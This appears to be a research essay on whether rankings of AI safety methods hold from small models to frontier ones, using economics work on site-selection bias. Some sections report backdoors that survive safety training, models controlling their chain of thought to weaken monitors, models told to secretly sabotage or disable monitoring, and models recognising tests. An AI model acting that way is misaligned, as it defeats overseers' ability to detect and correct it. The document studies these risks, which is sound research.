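For example, suppose the true cost is N^0.5 + 0.1·N^1.2, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The cost is 1.1 at 1 billion and 4.7 at 10 billion. A straight line through these two points on logarithmic axes has a slope of 0.64 and predicts a cost of 88 at 1,000 billion. The true cost there is 430, almost five times as much. The second term makes up only 9% of the cost at 1 billion, so a researcher who tests only small models could easily miss it.

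If some of the behaviors disappear in larger models, the proof does not apply, and small models could give too high an estimate. Canale's data weakly suggest that small models instead give too low an estimate. When Canale left out models below 3 billion parameters, the exponent rose from 0.48 to 0.71 for stated preferences and from −0.05 to 0.18 for false answers. Canale did not plan this check in advance, and a few sizes are not enough to determine the slope at the top of the range.

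### Where two methods cross

Canale measures one method per risk, so the exponents do not show whether a ranking would change with model size, but a hypothetical example shows how it could. Suppose two methods reach the same safety target, and for a model with N billion parameters, method A needs N^0.9 units of resources and method B needs 3·N^0.5. Method A would need fewer resources up to about 16 billion parameters, after which method B would need fewer.

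| Parameters | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 7 billion | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| 70 billion | 46 | 25 |
| 1,000 billion | 501 | 95 |

If method A costs N^0.9 and method B costs 3·N^0.5, where N is the model's size in billions of parameters, then A costs a third as much as B on a 1-billion-parameter model. The costs are equal at N = 3^2.5, or about 15.6 billion parameters. Above that size B is cheaper, and at 1,000 billion A costs about five times as much. Tests at 1, 3 and 7 billion would all find A cheaper.

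A developer with good estimates of both curves could predict where they cross, but small errors in the estimates change the prediction a lot. The costs would cross at 39 billion parameters if A's exponent were 0.8 instead of 0.9, and at 9 billion if it were 1.0. Canale's interval for sycophancy is several times wider than this range. The exponents are most useful when the two methods' costs grow at very different rates. When the exponents are close, a modest difference in starting cost can push the crossing beyond the size of any existing model.

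### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, researchers attack a model, add the successful attacks to its training data with the correct responses, and repeat. The main study of how this changes with model size is Howe, McKenzie and colleagues' *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They trained text classifiers with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters and attacked them by adding strings of characters to the input.

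Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably safer. The attack fooled the smallest classifier of film reviews nearly every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam detection, a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. With adversarial training, larger models reached the same robustness with fewer examples, but they needed more computing power in total because each example took more to process. Howe and colleagues also found that attackers could keep up with defenders by adding less computing power than the defenders added, though this advantage shrank as models grew.

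The exponent of 0.60 for spam classifiers comes from Canale's reanalysis of these data. The defense took about 0.3% as much computing power as the original training for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest one included, which had 2.6 billion parameters. The true exponent may be higher, because the experimenters trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5 to keep the total computing power similar. This probably led to an overestimate of the computing power needed to defend the small models.

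In the same data, two defenses ranked in the same order at every model size tested, across a more than 300-fold range. One trained the spam classifier on attacks from an optimizer that searches for the most damaging string, and the other trained it on random strings. The first brought the optimizer's success rate below 10% in every run, while the second's best results were between 15% and 35%. At every size, the first defense had the advantage of training on the attack used in the test, so the ranking might not hold against another kind of attack.

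### Backdoors that survive safety training

Removing a backdoor is a hard test for safety training, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger never sees the misbehavior it sets off. In an older experiment that Canale reviews, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, report a similar trend for models that carry out tasks on a computer. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on text that included a small amount of poisoned material, then gave all three the same clean training. Afterwards, the backdoor still worked in at least one of 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. On the largest model, DPO on ordinary safety examples lowered the figure only from 92% to 91%.

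The larger models may have retained the backdoor better, as Hu and colleagues suspect, or they may have learned it better in the first place. These figures are consistent with both explanations. Canale's experiment comes closer to distinguishing them, because the planted backdoor worked almost every time at all five model sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, before safety training began. When the defender knew the trigger and included it in the training, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size. When the defender didn't know it, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes.

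Ordinary safety training worked only on the 3-billion-parameter model, and its success at one size in the middle of the range has no obvious explanation. A developer who had tested only that model would have concluded that knowing the trigger was unnecessary, but after the same training, the backdoor in the 7-billion and 14-billion models still worked on most prompts containing the trigger. The backdoor may have been unusually hard to remove because it sat in a separate set of weights that the safety training could counteract but not change.

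## Whether the tested settings are a biased sample

Researchers rarely choose at random where to test a safety method. They may pick a model because anyone can download it, because rival papers used it, or because it misbehaves often enough to leave a method something to fix. The calculations of reversal risk above assumed that the target is a random draw from the same population as the tested settings. If researchers tend to test a method where it works unusually well, that assumption is false and the average of their results is too high. Economists call this site selection bias. Its most detailed measurement comes from Allcott's study of the letters about household energy use.

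### The home energy reports

Opower, a company that works for electric utilities, produces the letters. Each letter has a bar graph comparing the household's energy use with that of 100 neighbors in homes of similar size, and a list of tips for saving energy. Fifty-eight American utilities had started 111 randomized trials of these letters by February 2013, covering 8.6 million households, or about one in twelve in the country. Each trial counts as one site, and some utilities ran several.

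First-year savings ranged from 0.5% to 2.6% of a household's electricity use across sites, with a mean of 1.31%. Sampling error explains only a small part of this variation. Without it, the standard deviation between sites, τ, was about 0.4 percentage points. Poor implementation, which ruined the government's half of the contract-teacher experiment in Kenya, also explains little of the variation, because the letters were nearly the same everywhere and only 0.6% of households opted out in the first year.

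Allcott tested how well the first ten trials would have predicted the results of the other 101. Few policies are replicated ten times, and Allcott also had data on 508,295 households in those ten trials, including their heating and home size. Allcott made two predictions that adjusted for differences between the early and later sites, one using a regression and the other reweighting the early households to resemble the later ones.

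| Sites | Electricity saved |
|---|---|
| First ten, measured | 1.67% |
| Later 101, predicted by regression | 1.92% |
| Later 101, predicted by reweighting | 1.66% |
| Later 101, measured | 1.26% |

The predictions were too high by 0.66 and 0.41 percentage points, or about a half and a third of the true savings. In a nationwide program, errors of this size would overstate first-year electricity savings by $560 million to $920 million. The standard errors were all below 0.1 percentage points, so data on more households at the same ten sites would not have corrected the predictions.

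The regression even moved the prediction in the wrong direction. More homes at the later sites had electric heating, and homes with electric heating had saved more in the early trials, so the regression predicted larger savings. The later sites actually saved less, for reasons that the household data did not capture.

### How the early sites came to be unusual

Some of the selection happened within utilities. Many started with their heaviest users. These households have more electricity to save, and they learn from the letter that they use more than their neighbors. If the program worked, the utility extended it to other customers. On average, each new site at the same utility saved 0.09 points less than the one before. About a third of that drop disappeared when Allcott accounted for how much electricity the households used.

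Selection among utilities was mostly unintentional. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities, through personal contacts and cold calls, to sign up the first ten. Utilities with richer and more environmentally minded customers were more likely to agree, and those customers also responded more to the letters. Most for-profit utilities waited until others had shown that the program worked. Their customers saved about half a percentage point less than customers of cooperatives, perhaps because they paid less attention to mail from their utility.

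Selection can also make a program look worse than it is. Large utilities were more likely to join the Opower program, and their customers seem to have saved slightly less energy, possibly because people in cities are less likely to know their neighbors. In the early trials, the selection effects that raised average savings were stronger.

The utility characteristics Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites. Allcott therefore warns that even a national forecast based on 111 trials could be biased.

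### Identical sites or unbiased sites

Extrapolating from one site to another requires a different assumption from extrapolating from many sites to many. Let effect(s, x) be the average effect at site s on people with characteristics x. With one tested site s and one target t, the researcher has to assume that the sites are identical in this respect:

effect(s, x) = effect(t, x)

With many sites, the researcher can make do with a weaker assumption, that there is no site selection bias:

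mean of effect(s, x) over tested sites = mean of effect(s, x) over target sites

Individual sites can then differ by any amount, provided the differences average out. This will happen if researchers draw a large number of sites at random, but it may not if the sites volunteer.

This explains both the value of replication and its limit. Ignoring sampling error within sites, the average over k tested sites is

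average of tested sites = average of target sites + selection bias + chance error

The chance error has a standard deviation of about τ/√k, so it shrinks as researchers add sites. The selection bias doesn't depend on k, so it stays the same if the new sites come from the same selective process as the old ones.

The Opower figures show how much accuracy a biased sample can lose. Savings varied between sites with a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points, including sampling error, so the average of two randomly chosen sites would typically miss the average of all 111 by about 0.31 points. The first ten sites missed it by 0.36 points, so they were less accurate than two random sites would typically be. The 46 sites that started after January 2012 saved only 1.05% on average, so the first 65 must have averaged about 1.49%. That is still 0.18 points too high, which is about the error expected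 from six random sites.

### Why Allcott still prefers trials

If trials happen in unusual places, a researcher might instead study ordinary places with cheaper, non-randomized methods. Allcott tested such methods on the first ten sites, using only the households that received letters. The randomized trials had found electricity savings of 1.67%. Comparing the households' use before and after the program, adjusted for the weather, gave an estimate of 2.92%, and using other utilities in the same state as a comparison group gave 2.88%.

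Allcott then compared two ways of estimating the savings at each of the ten sites. The before-and-after method typically missed by 2.1 points, while the plain average of the other nine trials missed by 0.4. By the rule given earlier, a biased local estimate is better than a precise trial at another site only if its bias is below √2·τ, which is about 0.6 points here. The before-and-after estimates were much too biased to meet that condition. Pritchett and Sandefur found that local estimates were the more accurate choice for microcredit, migration and education, so which method is better depends on the program.

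An AI company is in a similar position if it switches from method B to method A when it releases a new model, then compares the number of harmful incidents with last year's. The model, its users and the people attacking it have all changed. A controlled comparison of A and B on a different model could easily be a better guide. A company that can train the target model with each method doesn't need either comparison, because it can test the methods on that model directly.

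### When selection changes a ranking

Allcott's sites compared a program with no program, while a developer choosing between two methods needs to know their difference. Selection then matters only as far as it favors one of them:

observed lead of A over B = true lead + bias of A − bias of B

If researchers test both methods on models that are unusually easy to improve, both may look 10 points better than they would on the target, but one method's lead over the other stays the same. The inflated scores would still mislead anyone deciding whether the treated model is safe enough to release.

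In medicine, a bias of this kind may have reversed a ranking. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s of carotid endarterectomy, an operation on a hardened artery in the neck. Only hospitals and surgeons with experience and low death rates could take part. After the trials went well, use of the operation nearly doubled. But Wennberg and colleagues later found that significantly more patients died at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients. Testing at the best hospitals favored the operation because surgery depends more on the surgeon's skill than drug treatment does. A safety method that needs careful tuning could have the same advantage when its inventors run the tests.

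In the earlier example, where A's average lead was 6 points and τ was 5, the chance that B is better on the target was 11.5% after unlimited tests. Suppose selection inflated that average by 3 points, so A's true average lead is 3. That is 3/5 = 0.6 standard deviations above zero, and the chance that B is better rises to 27%.

| Settings tested | Risk of reversal if the developer ignores selection | Actual risk |
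|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 34% |
| 10 | 13% | 28.5% |
| Unlimited | 11.5% | 27% |

More tests lower the actual risk only slightly, but they nearly halve the developer's estimate of it. A developer with a hundred biased results may therefore misjudge the risk by more than a developer with one.

It doesn't take much selection to inflate the average by 3 points. Suppose the true leads follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 5, and each additional point of lead raises the logarithm of a setting's chance of being tested by c. The bias is then

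bias = c·τ²

With c at 0.12, a setting where A leads by 8 points is 1.8 times as likely to be tested as one where A leads by 3, and the bias is 0.12 × 25 = 3 points. The tested leads would still have a standard deviation of 5, so the selection could not be detected from the results. If τ were 2 instead of 5, the same preference would add only half a point. Selection causes little bias when the difference between two methods is about the same in every setting.

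### Inventors who choose their own tests

Most papers that introduce a safety method also compare it with rivals in settings the inventors chose. The study of Beacon by Chen, Zhang and colleagues is typical. Its main comparison covers two Qwen3 models and two DeepSeek-style models, and Beacon has the lowest average safety error on all four. ThinkSafe ranks second on both Qwen3 models, GRPO on the smaller DeepSeek-style model and STAR-1 on the larger.

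Beacon leads the runner-up by 2.6 to 8.4 points, so it may be the best of these methods. But the results would look much the same if its inventors had kept developing it on these models and benchmarks until it won, while running the other methods with standard settings. It is well documented that inventors choose their own tests, but any estimate of how much this inflates their results is conjecture.

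In the same data, SafeChain, one of the rival methods, lowered the safety error by more than 5 points on each of the two DeepSeek-style models but raised it by more than 9 points on each of the two Qwen3 models. A paper that tested only one of these pairs would present SafeChain as either an improvement or harmful, depending on which pair it chose.

Researchers could measure this bias by comparing a method's average lead over a given rival in the paper that introduced it with its lead in later papers that use it as a baseline. If the inventors' choices make no difference, the two leads should be about the same.

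### Models with the most room to improve

Chen and colleagues state how they chose models in their August 2026 study of methods invented by AI agents. For each failure, they considered only models whose untreated score was between 0.05 and 0.9 (1 is perfect) on every benchmark, with at least 25 usable examples per benchmark. They then picked the model with the most room to improve.

They had good reasons for this. You can't tell which method is better from a model that already scores 0.95. A score near zero may mean that the model lacks an ability that safety training wouldn't supply, such as understanding the question. They also wanted to imitate the real task of fixing a failure that a model has.

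Still, the rule resembles the utilities' habit of starting with the heaviest users, and it probably makes methods look more effective than they would be on an average model. An untreated score can also be low partly by chance. On a benchmark with 200 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a model chosen for its low score would probably do a little better if tested again without treatment.

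Most of this cancels out in a ranking, because every method for a given failure starts from the same model and the same untreated score. It doesn't cancel out if one method benefits more from a high failure rate. In the earlier example, method B removed more failures than A but caused needless refusals, so it was better only on models that failed more than 10% of the time. Researchers who always chose the worst-behaved model would recommend B even to developers whose models rarely fail. The selection rule is documented, but nobody has shown that it changed any ranking.

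### The best of 150 scores

Selecting methods, rather than settings, can also introduce bias. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that luck inflates the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. This bias does not cancel when methods are compared, because it affects only the winner's score.

Selection bias matters most when the winner's rival went through less selection. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures, and trained a model on each idea three times. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every method and idea were equally good and that a single score had a standard error of 3 points. The best of 150 single scores would be about 8 points too high on average. The best of about four human ideas per failure, each averaged over three runs, would be less than 2 points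 too high. The agents would therefore appear to win by about 6 points through luck alone.

The actual methods differed a good deal in quality, so luck explains less of the lead, and the winners also beat the untreated model on benchmarks that weren't used to choose them. Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest with human researchers as a direct comparison, mainly because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. This bias is the easiest to remove of those discussed here, because researchers only have to train and score the winner again and report the new score.

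### Results that nobody publishes

If researchers publish a comparison only when their new method wins, readers see a biased sample even if the tested settings were representative. Suppose the new method, A, leads B by a true average of 3 points, the standard deviation of the true lead across settings (τ) is 5 points, and each test has a standard error of 2 points. B would come out ahead in about 29% of tests. If those tests stayed unpublished, the average published lead for A would be 5.6 points, almost double the true average.

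The published results would also agree with one another more closely than they should. Estimating τ from them in the usual way would give about 3.2 instead of 5, and would put the chance of a reversal at 4% when it would actually be 27%.

Selective publication is well documented in economics, as in the nudge trials described earlier, but for AI safety methods it is a conjecture. AI safety researchers have the same incentives, but they rarely register their comparisons in advance, so nobody knows how many go unpublished. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper describing its method before seeing any results, and the system locked the text. A public register of such descriptions would let readers count the comparisons that were never published.

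### Open models in place of closed ones

In the August 2026 study, the agents developed their methods for all ten failures on small open models. Nearly all the other comparisons of safety methods across model sizes also used open models.

Chen and colleagues did run one experiment on a closed model, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is encouraging evidence that such fixes can work on a far more capable model. But Sonnet 5 could change only the training data, not the training method, so the experiment can't show whether methods rank in the same order on open and closed models.

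The tested settings could plausibly favor some methods over others. For example, open models may have had lighter safety training and still have simple failures that a basic method can fix. A method aimed at rarer failures could do better on a model whose maker has already fixed the simple ones. This is a guess, and the tested settings could instead favor methods aimed at rarer failures.

### Drawing settings at random

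Allcott considers several remedies and finds that most help little. Adjusting for household characteristics failed in the Opower trials. Adjusting for utility characteristics became reliable only with more than about 25 sites, and a random sample of the same size still did better. Comparing the tested sites with the target population can reveal a bias but can't remove it. Deliberately testing in varied places may not be enough, since the first ten Opower sites already varied in ways that seemed relevant. Allcott also suggests trying harder to recruit reluctant partners, which in AI would be the companies with closed models.

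To address the cause of the bias, researchers could list every model and benchmark they can use, draw some at random, run all the methods on each and publish every result. The draw should come after the inventors have finished their methods, so that nobody can tune a method to the chosen settings.

They could also divide the list into groups, such as model families or ranges of untreated failure rates, and draw from each. When Allcott simulated this with two groups of utilities, most of the benefit came from drawing at random, and grouping reduced the prediction error by only about 6.5% in samples of fewer than 14 sites.

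Unlike economists, AI researchers don't need a utility company or government ministry to agree to take part in a study. But a sample can represent only the list it was drawn from, so if the list contains no closed models, the result may not hold for them.

### Choosing the most informative settings

When researchers can run only one or two tests, a random draw may pick a very unusual setting. In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024) instead choose sites by how much researchers could learn from them about all the others. Their example is a program that helps migrant workers in South Asia send money home by phone. An earlier trial had succeeded on one route in Bangladesh, between the capital and a poor, distant district where large benefits were likely. Hundreds of other routes were candidates for the next trials.

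Gechter and colleagues begin with prior beliefs about how large the effect is on each route and how closely the effects on different routes are related. For every possible set of test sites, they simulate the results, update their beliefs about all the other routes and decide where to run the program. They then choose the set that leads to the greatest expected welfare.

The chosen sites tend to be typical, because a result from a typical site is informative about many others. The method also gives most weight to sites where the right decision is uncertain. In one analysis, Gechter and colleagues call a site marginal if the program has at least a 25% chance of being worth its cost there and at least a 25% chance of not being. For two safety methods with a τ of 5, the marginal targets would be those with an expected lead below about 3.4 points. There is little reason to run a test that could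 only confirm an expected lead of 15 points.

In simulations by Gechter and colleagues, testing where the program looked most promising and naively extrapolating could leave people worse off than running no new trial. This is a strong argument against testing a safety method only where its inventors expect it to work best. Testing at a single random site brought almost no benefit. But Gechter and colleagues paired random sites with a crude decision rule, which adopted the program everywhere or nowhere depending on the average result, so the rule may be part of the reason random sites did poorly. They also judged every design by the same prior they had used to find the best one, which guaranteed that their own design would score highest.

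Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2024), in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*, do without a prior. They assume that researchers know a limit C(s, t) on how far the effects at sites s and t can differ. They then choose the k test sites that minimize

sum over targets t of C(nearest test site to t, t)

Companies solve the same problem when they place k warehouses to keep customers as close as possible to a warehouse. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that this choice minimizes the worst-case loss from wrong decisions if the limits are consistent with one another and large compared with the noise in each test. The proof covers only designs that pick sites deliberately, so it doesn't show whether a random draw could do better.

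Suppose a developer wants to choose between two safety methods for models with 10, 30 and 1,000 billion parameters, and the difference between the methods can change by at most 5 points for each tenfold change in model size. The table shows the most that this difference could change, in points, between each test model and each target model.

| Test model | Target of 10 billion | Target of 30 billion | Target of 1,000 billion | Sum |
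|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.0 | 7.4 | 15.0 | 27.4 |
| 8 billion | 0.5 | 2.9 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| 70 billion | 4.2 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 11.8 |

If the developer can run only one test, it should use the 70-billion-parameter model. Adding the 8-billion model as a second test lowers the sum to 8.1, while adding the 1-billion model instead would not lower it.

The weak point is the limit of 5 points per tenfold step in model size. In Li's mathematics scores, the difference between SFT and SimPO changed by 25 points between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which is less than a tenfold step. The choice of test models doesn't depend on the exact limit. If the limit were 40 points, every number in the table would be eight times as large and the same models would still be best, but the developer would have much less reason to trust the results.

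Formal designs for choosing test sites don't always beat random choice. *AExGym* (2024), a set of benchmarks for designing experiments, includes data compiled by Meager, who analyzed the microcredit trials. The task was to choose test sites and then guess whether each remaining site had a positive or negative effect. A standard design that picks sites by their features did worse than random choice. Its guesses stopped improving as more sites were added, while those from random choice improved steadily. This design, which is not one of the two above, often favors sites with extreme features, and that may be why it did badly.

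For small models, where another test takes little compute, choosing settings at random is safer because it doesn't depend on knowing which features matter. For two or three runs on an expensive model, a design that favors typical settings makes more sense, as long as researchers also check whether different assumptions would lead to the same settings.

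## What follows for frontier models

Frontier models are usually larger and more capable than every model in the published comparisons. The earlier calculations of reversal risk assumed that the target came from the same population as the tested settings, so they don't directly apply to frontier models. Testing more small models, or choosing them at random, doesn't solve this problem.

### Beyond the tested range

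Reweighting works only if some of the tests resemble the target. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, derives the error that results when part of the target resembles none of them. If p is that part's share of the target, and researchers have measured everything else that matters,

error = p × (average advantage in the covered part − average advantage in the rest)

Suppose method A leads method B by 6 points on requests that small models can also attempt, and these make up 60% of the frontier model's work. The other 40% is beyond small models, such as software projects that take days. If A trails B by more than 9 points on that work, B is better overall, because 0.4 × 9 = 0.6 × 6. The developer can't tell from the existing tests whether A trails by that much, but can consider whether a 15-point swing between the two kinds of work is plausible.

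Huang does a similar calculation for an experiment with cash grants in northern Uganda. Everyone in it had applied for a grant, so the results contain no information about people who would never have applied. Huang warns that measuring more characteristics of the participants can't fix this. The estimated effect on earnings would vanish if the experiment had missed 18% of the population and membership in that group explained 18% of the variation in effects. For the effect on hours of job training to vanish, both figures would have to reach 37%.

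The example of A and B is optimistic, because it assumes that A's lead on ordinary requests is the same on a large model as on a small one. If model size changes the lead, nothing in the target resembles the tests and p is 1. Huang points out that in that case the experiment can't show how large the effect is in the target.

*Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) describes three options for researchers when a group is missing from their data. The example is a trial of two text messages, one offering home test kits for sexually transmitted infections and the other offering tests at a clinic. The researchers deleted the women from the data and tried to predict the difference between the messages for a simulated group of patients that was 57% women. They could limit the answer to men, assume that gender makes no difference, or add outside knowledge about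 how women respond. Only the third option gave an accurate answer for the whole group, and only when the outside knowledge was well chosen.

A developer has the same choices with model size. Zivich and colleagues note that letting men stand in for women amounts to using an outside model that always adds zero. So a developer who applies a ranking from small models to a frontier model is also extrapolating, assuming that size changes nothing.

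Zivich and colleagues let the outside model's parameters vary over a plausible range. Suppose A leads by exactly 6 points at 10 billion parameters, and the target is two tenfold steps larger, at 1,000 billion. If the change in A's lead per step has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points, and is the same for both steps, the chance that B is better on the target is 16%. If the developer instead expects the lead to shrink by 2 points per step, with the same standard deviation, the chance is 37%. The test results are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the developer believes about the trend.

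More data from the tested range may not settle which belief is right. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) simulates an HIV study that leaves out part of the range of a blood-cell count. In one scenario, extending a straight line into the missing range gives the right answer. In the other, the pattern changes only within the missing range, so the line is wrong there despite fitting the observed data equally well. To tell the scenarios apart, researchers would need to know why the pattern holds.

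### Whether capable models differ in kind

Some researchers expect the pattern to change at the point where testing becomes impossible. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them or to resist being aligned. The alignment must then hold after the AI becomes able to do those things if it prefers to. Developers can't thoroughly test a method under those later conditions because they may not survive a failure. Testing more model sizes doesn't solve this, since all the tests are done before an AI has that much power.

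In the LessWrong discussion of *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, one participant replies that the two regimes may be similar in the respects that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. This is a fair reply to the abstract argument, which shows that the regimes don't overlap but not that a method will fail in the second one. Estimating the risk requires examining what a particular method depends on and whether that changes with capability.

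Monitoring a model's written reasoning is a good example. Many models write out a chain of thought before they act, and a second model can read it for signs of misconduct. This works less well if the first model can control what it writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, measures this ability with mostly harmless instructions, such as to reason only in lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of similar length, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Testing this kind of monitoring only on GPT-5.5 would have revealed almost none of the ability that could weaken it.

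The ranking of monitoring methods also changed between OpenAI's tests. In its standard tests, monitors given the model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors given only its actions. When OpenAI gave models a coding task and told them to secretly carry out sabotage as well, such as disabling monitoring, monitors given the actions did better than those given only the reasoning. The tests differed in several ways, so greater capability may not have caused the change. But which monitor is better at detecting hidden intentions matters only once a model is able to hide them.

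Chen and colleagues raise a related problem for their automated search. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, so methods cannot be ranked on them.

People who expect less of a break note that trends have often been smooth. As described earlier, several apparent jumps in ability disappeared when researchers gave the models equal preparation. Even evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a test, seemed to grow predictably. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it follows a power law in model size, based on Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and two other model families.

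A closer study weakened the evidence for that regularity. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, with more sizes per family, and found no universal power law. As models grew, evaluation awareness both rose and fell in some families and only declined in others. The layers where a simple classifier could read it best also shifted, from late layers in small Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models to early layers in larger ones. A safety method that edits one layer could therefore lose its effect on a larger model even if the behavior it targets is just as strong.

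Gradual progress is a better reason for optimism than smooth curves. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, that developers can evolve their safeguards "incrementally with our models". A company that already has a frontier model only has to extrapolate to the next one, a much shorter step than extrapolating from a 7-billion-parameter model. But a property that matters for safety can still change a lot in that step, as when control over the chain of thought almost quadrupled between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

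### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness matters for rankings because a safety score may reflect how a model behaves when it thinks someone is watching. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognize a test. Then

measured failure rate = (1 − share of tests recognized) × true failure rate

The table applies this to two invented methods.

| Method | True failure rate | Tests recognized | Measured failure rate |
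|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 4.0% |
| B | 6% | 10% | 5.4% |

The test ranks A first, although a model treated with A would fail more often in use. If the model recognized half the tests under both methods, the measured failure rates would be 5% and 3%, and the order would be correct. Recognition makes every method look safer than it is, but it reverses a ranking only if the methods affect recognition differently. A method could affect recognition by training the model on examples that resemble tests. A small model that recognizes hardly any tests would give the correct order, so the measured order could reverse on a larger model that recognizes more of them, even if the true order stayed the same.

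Models can often tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe could partly separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it examined. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe at its best layer would pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models also behave differently in the two settings, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, an AAP press release about an international expert report.

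This has already made evaluators doubt their results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. OpenAI reports that Apollo concluded Astra's low rate of misbehavior was not substantial evidence about its alignment, given these mentions and the short testing period. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), however, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 was occasionally unsure whether it was in a test but rarely certain that it was.

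Developers can check whether a ranking holds when they exclude tasks where models showed signs of evaluation awareness. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each continue them with simulated tools. Astra's actions drew 34 flags for serious misbehavior, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Astra's reasoning also showed signs of evaluation awareness more often, in 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8% for Sol, which could have explained its better record. But when OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. The same check would work for safety methods, although OpenAI used it here to compare models.

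In their searches on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model show significantly more evaluation awareness than before, as judged from the audit conversations. This check can't catch awareness that the model doesn't express. One of the searches used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reports that the released version doesn't always verbalize its awareness. A method that taught the model to recognize tests without saying so might therefore have passed.

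The best way to reduce test recognition seems to depend on model size too. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) compares rewriting test prompts with steering the model's hidden states. Steering failed on the smaller models, and rewriting lost much of its effect on the larger ones. However, the study concentrates on models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. Combining the two methods changed the models' behavior on about 71% of 200 prompts that had strongly triggered recognition.

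### From a 4-billion-parameter model to Claude Sonnet 4

Two experiments at Anthropic tested what happens when a developer applies an automated search for safety methods to one of its own models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The researchers scored each method by performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure from Burns and colleagues that is 0 if the strong model only matches the weaker one and 1 if it performs as well as it would if trained on correct labels.

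The teacher and student were Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and their task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some repeatedly picked lucky training runs, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

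Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' ideas on other tasks, changing the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best idea had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, the latter about double the human baseline. The two ideas kept their order on both tasks, but the weaker one, which reached 0.75 on mathematics, made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's own untrained judgments, which were much less accurate on code.

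For the test on a production model, they chose a method with a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report lists another with 0.93. The chosen method corrects the teacher's labels using the strong model's own opinion. It asks the strong model which answer is better, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example, and combines the two by Bayes' rule:

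probability that A is better ∝ P(teacher's label | A is better) × strong model's probability for A

The method can correct the teacher's mistakes only where the strong model's probability clearly favors the other answer. Suppose the teacher chooses answer A and is right 70% of the time. If the strong model gives A a probability of 20%, the combined probability of A is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or 37%, so the method changes the label to B. If the strong model gives A 45%, the combined probability is 66% and the label stays A.

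On Claude Sonnet 4, the best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues found that the model's preferences on the company's data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, by asking only for a one-token choice between A and B. Letting the model reason first might have produced clearer preferences, but they didn't try it.

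Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The experiment tested only one method on Sonnet 4, so it gives little evidence about whether rankings transfer. It shows that a method can close most of the gap on small models and have almost no measurable effect on a production model. The developer could have seen the warning sign before training by measuring how strong the model's preferences were.

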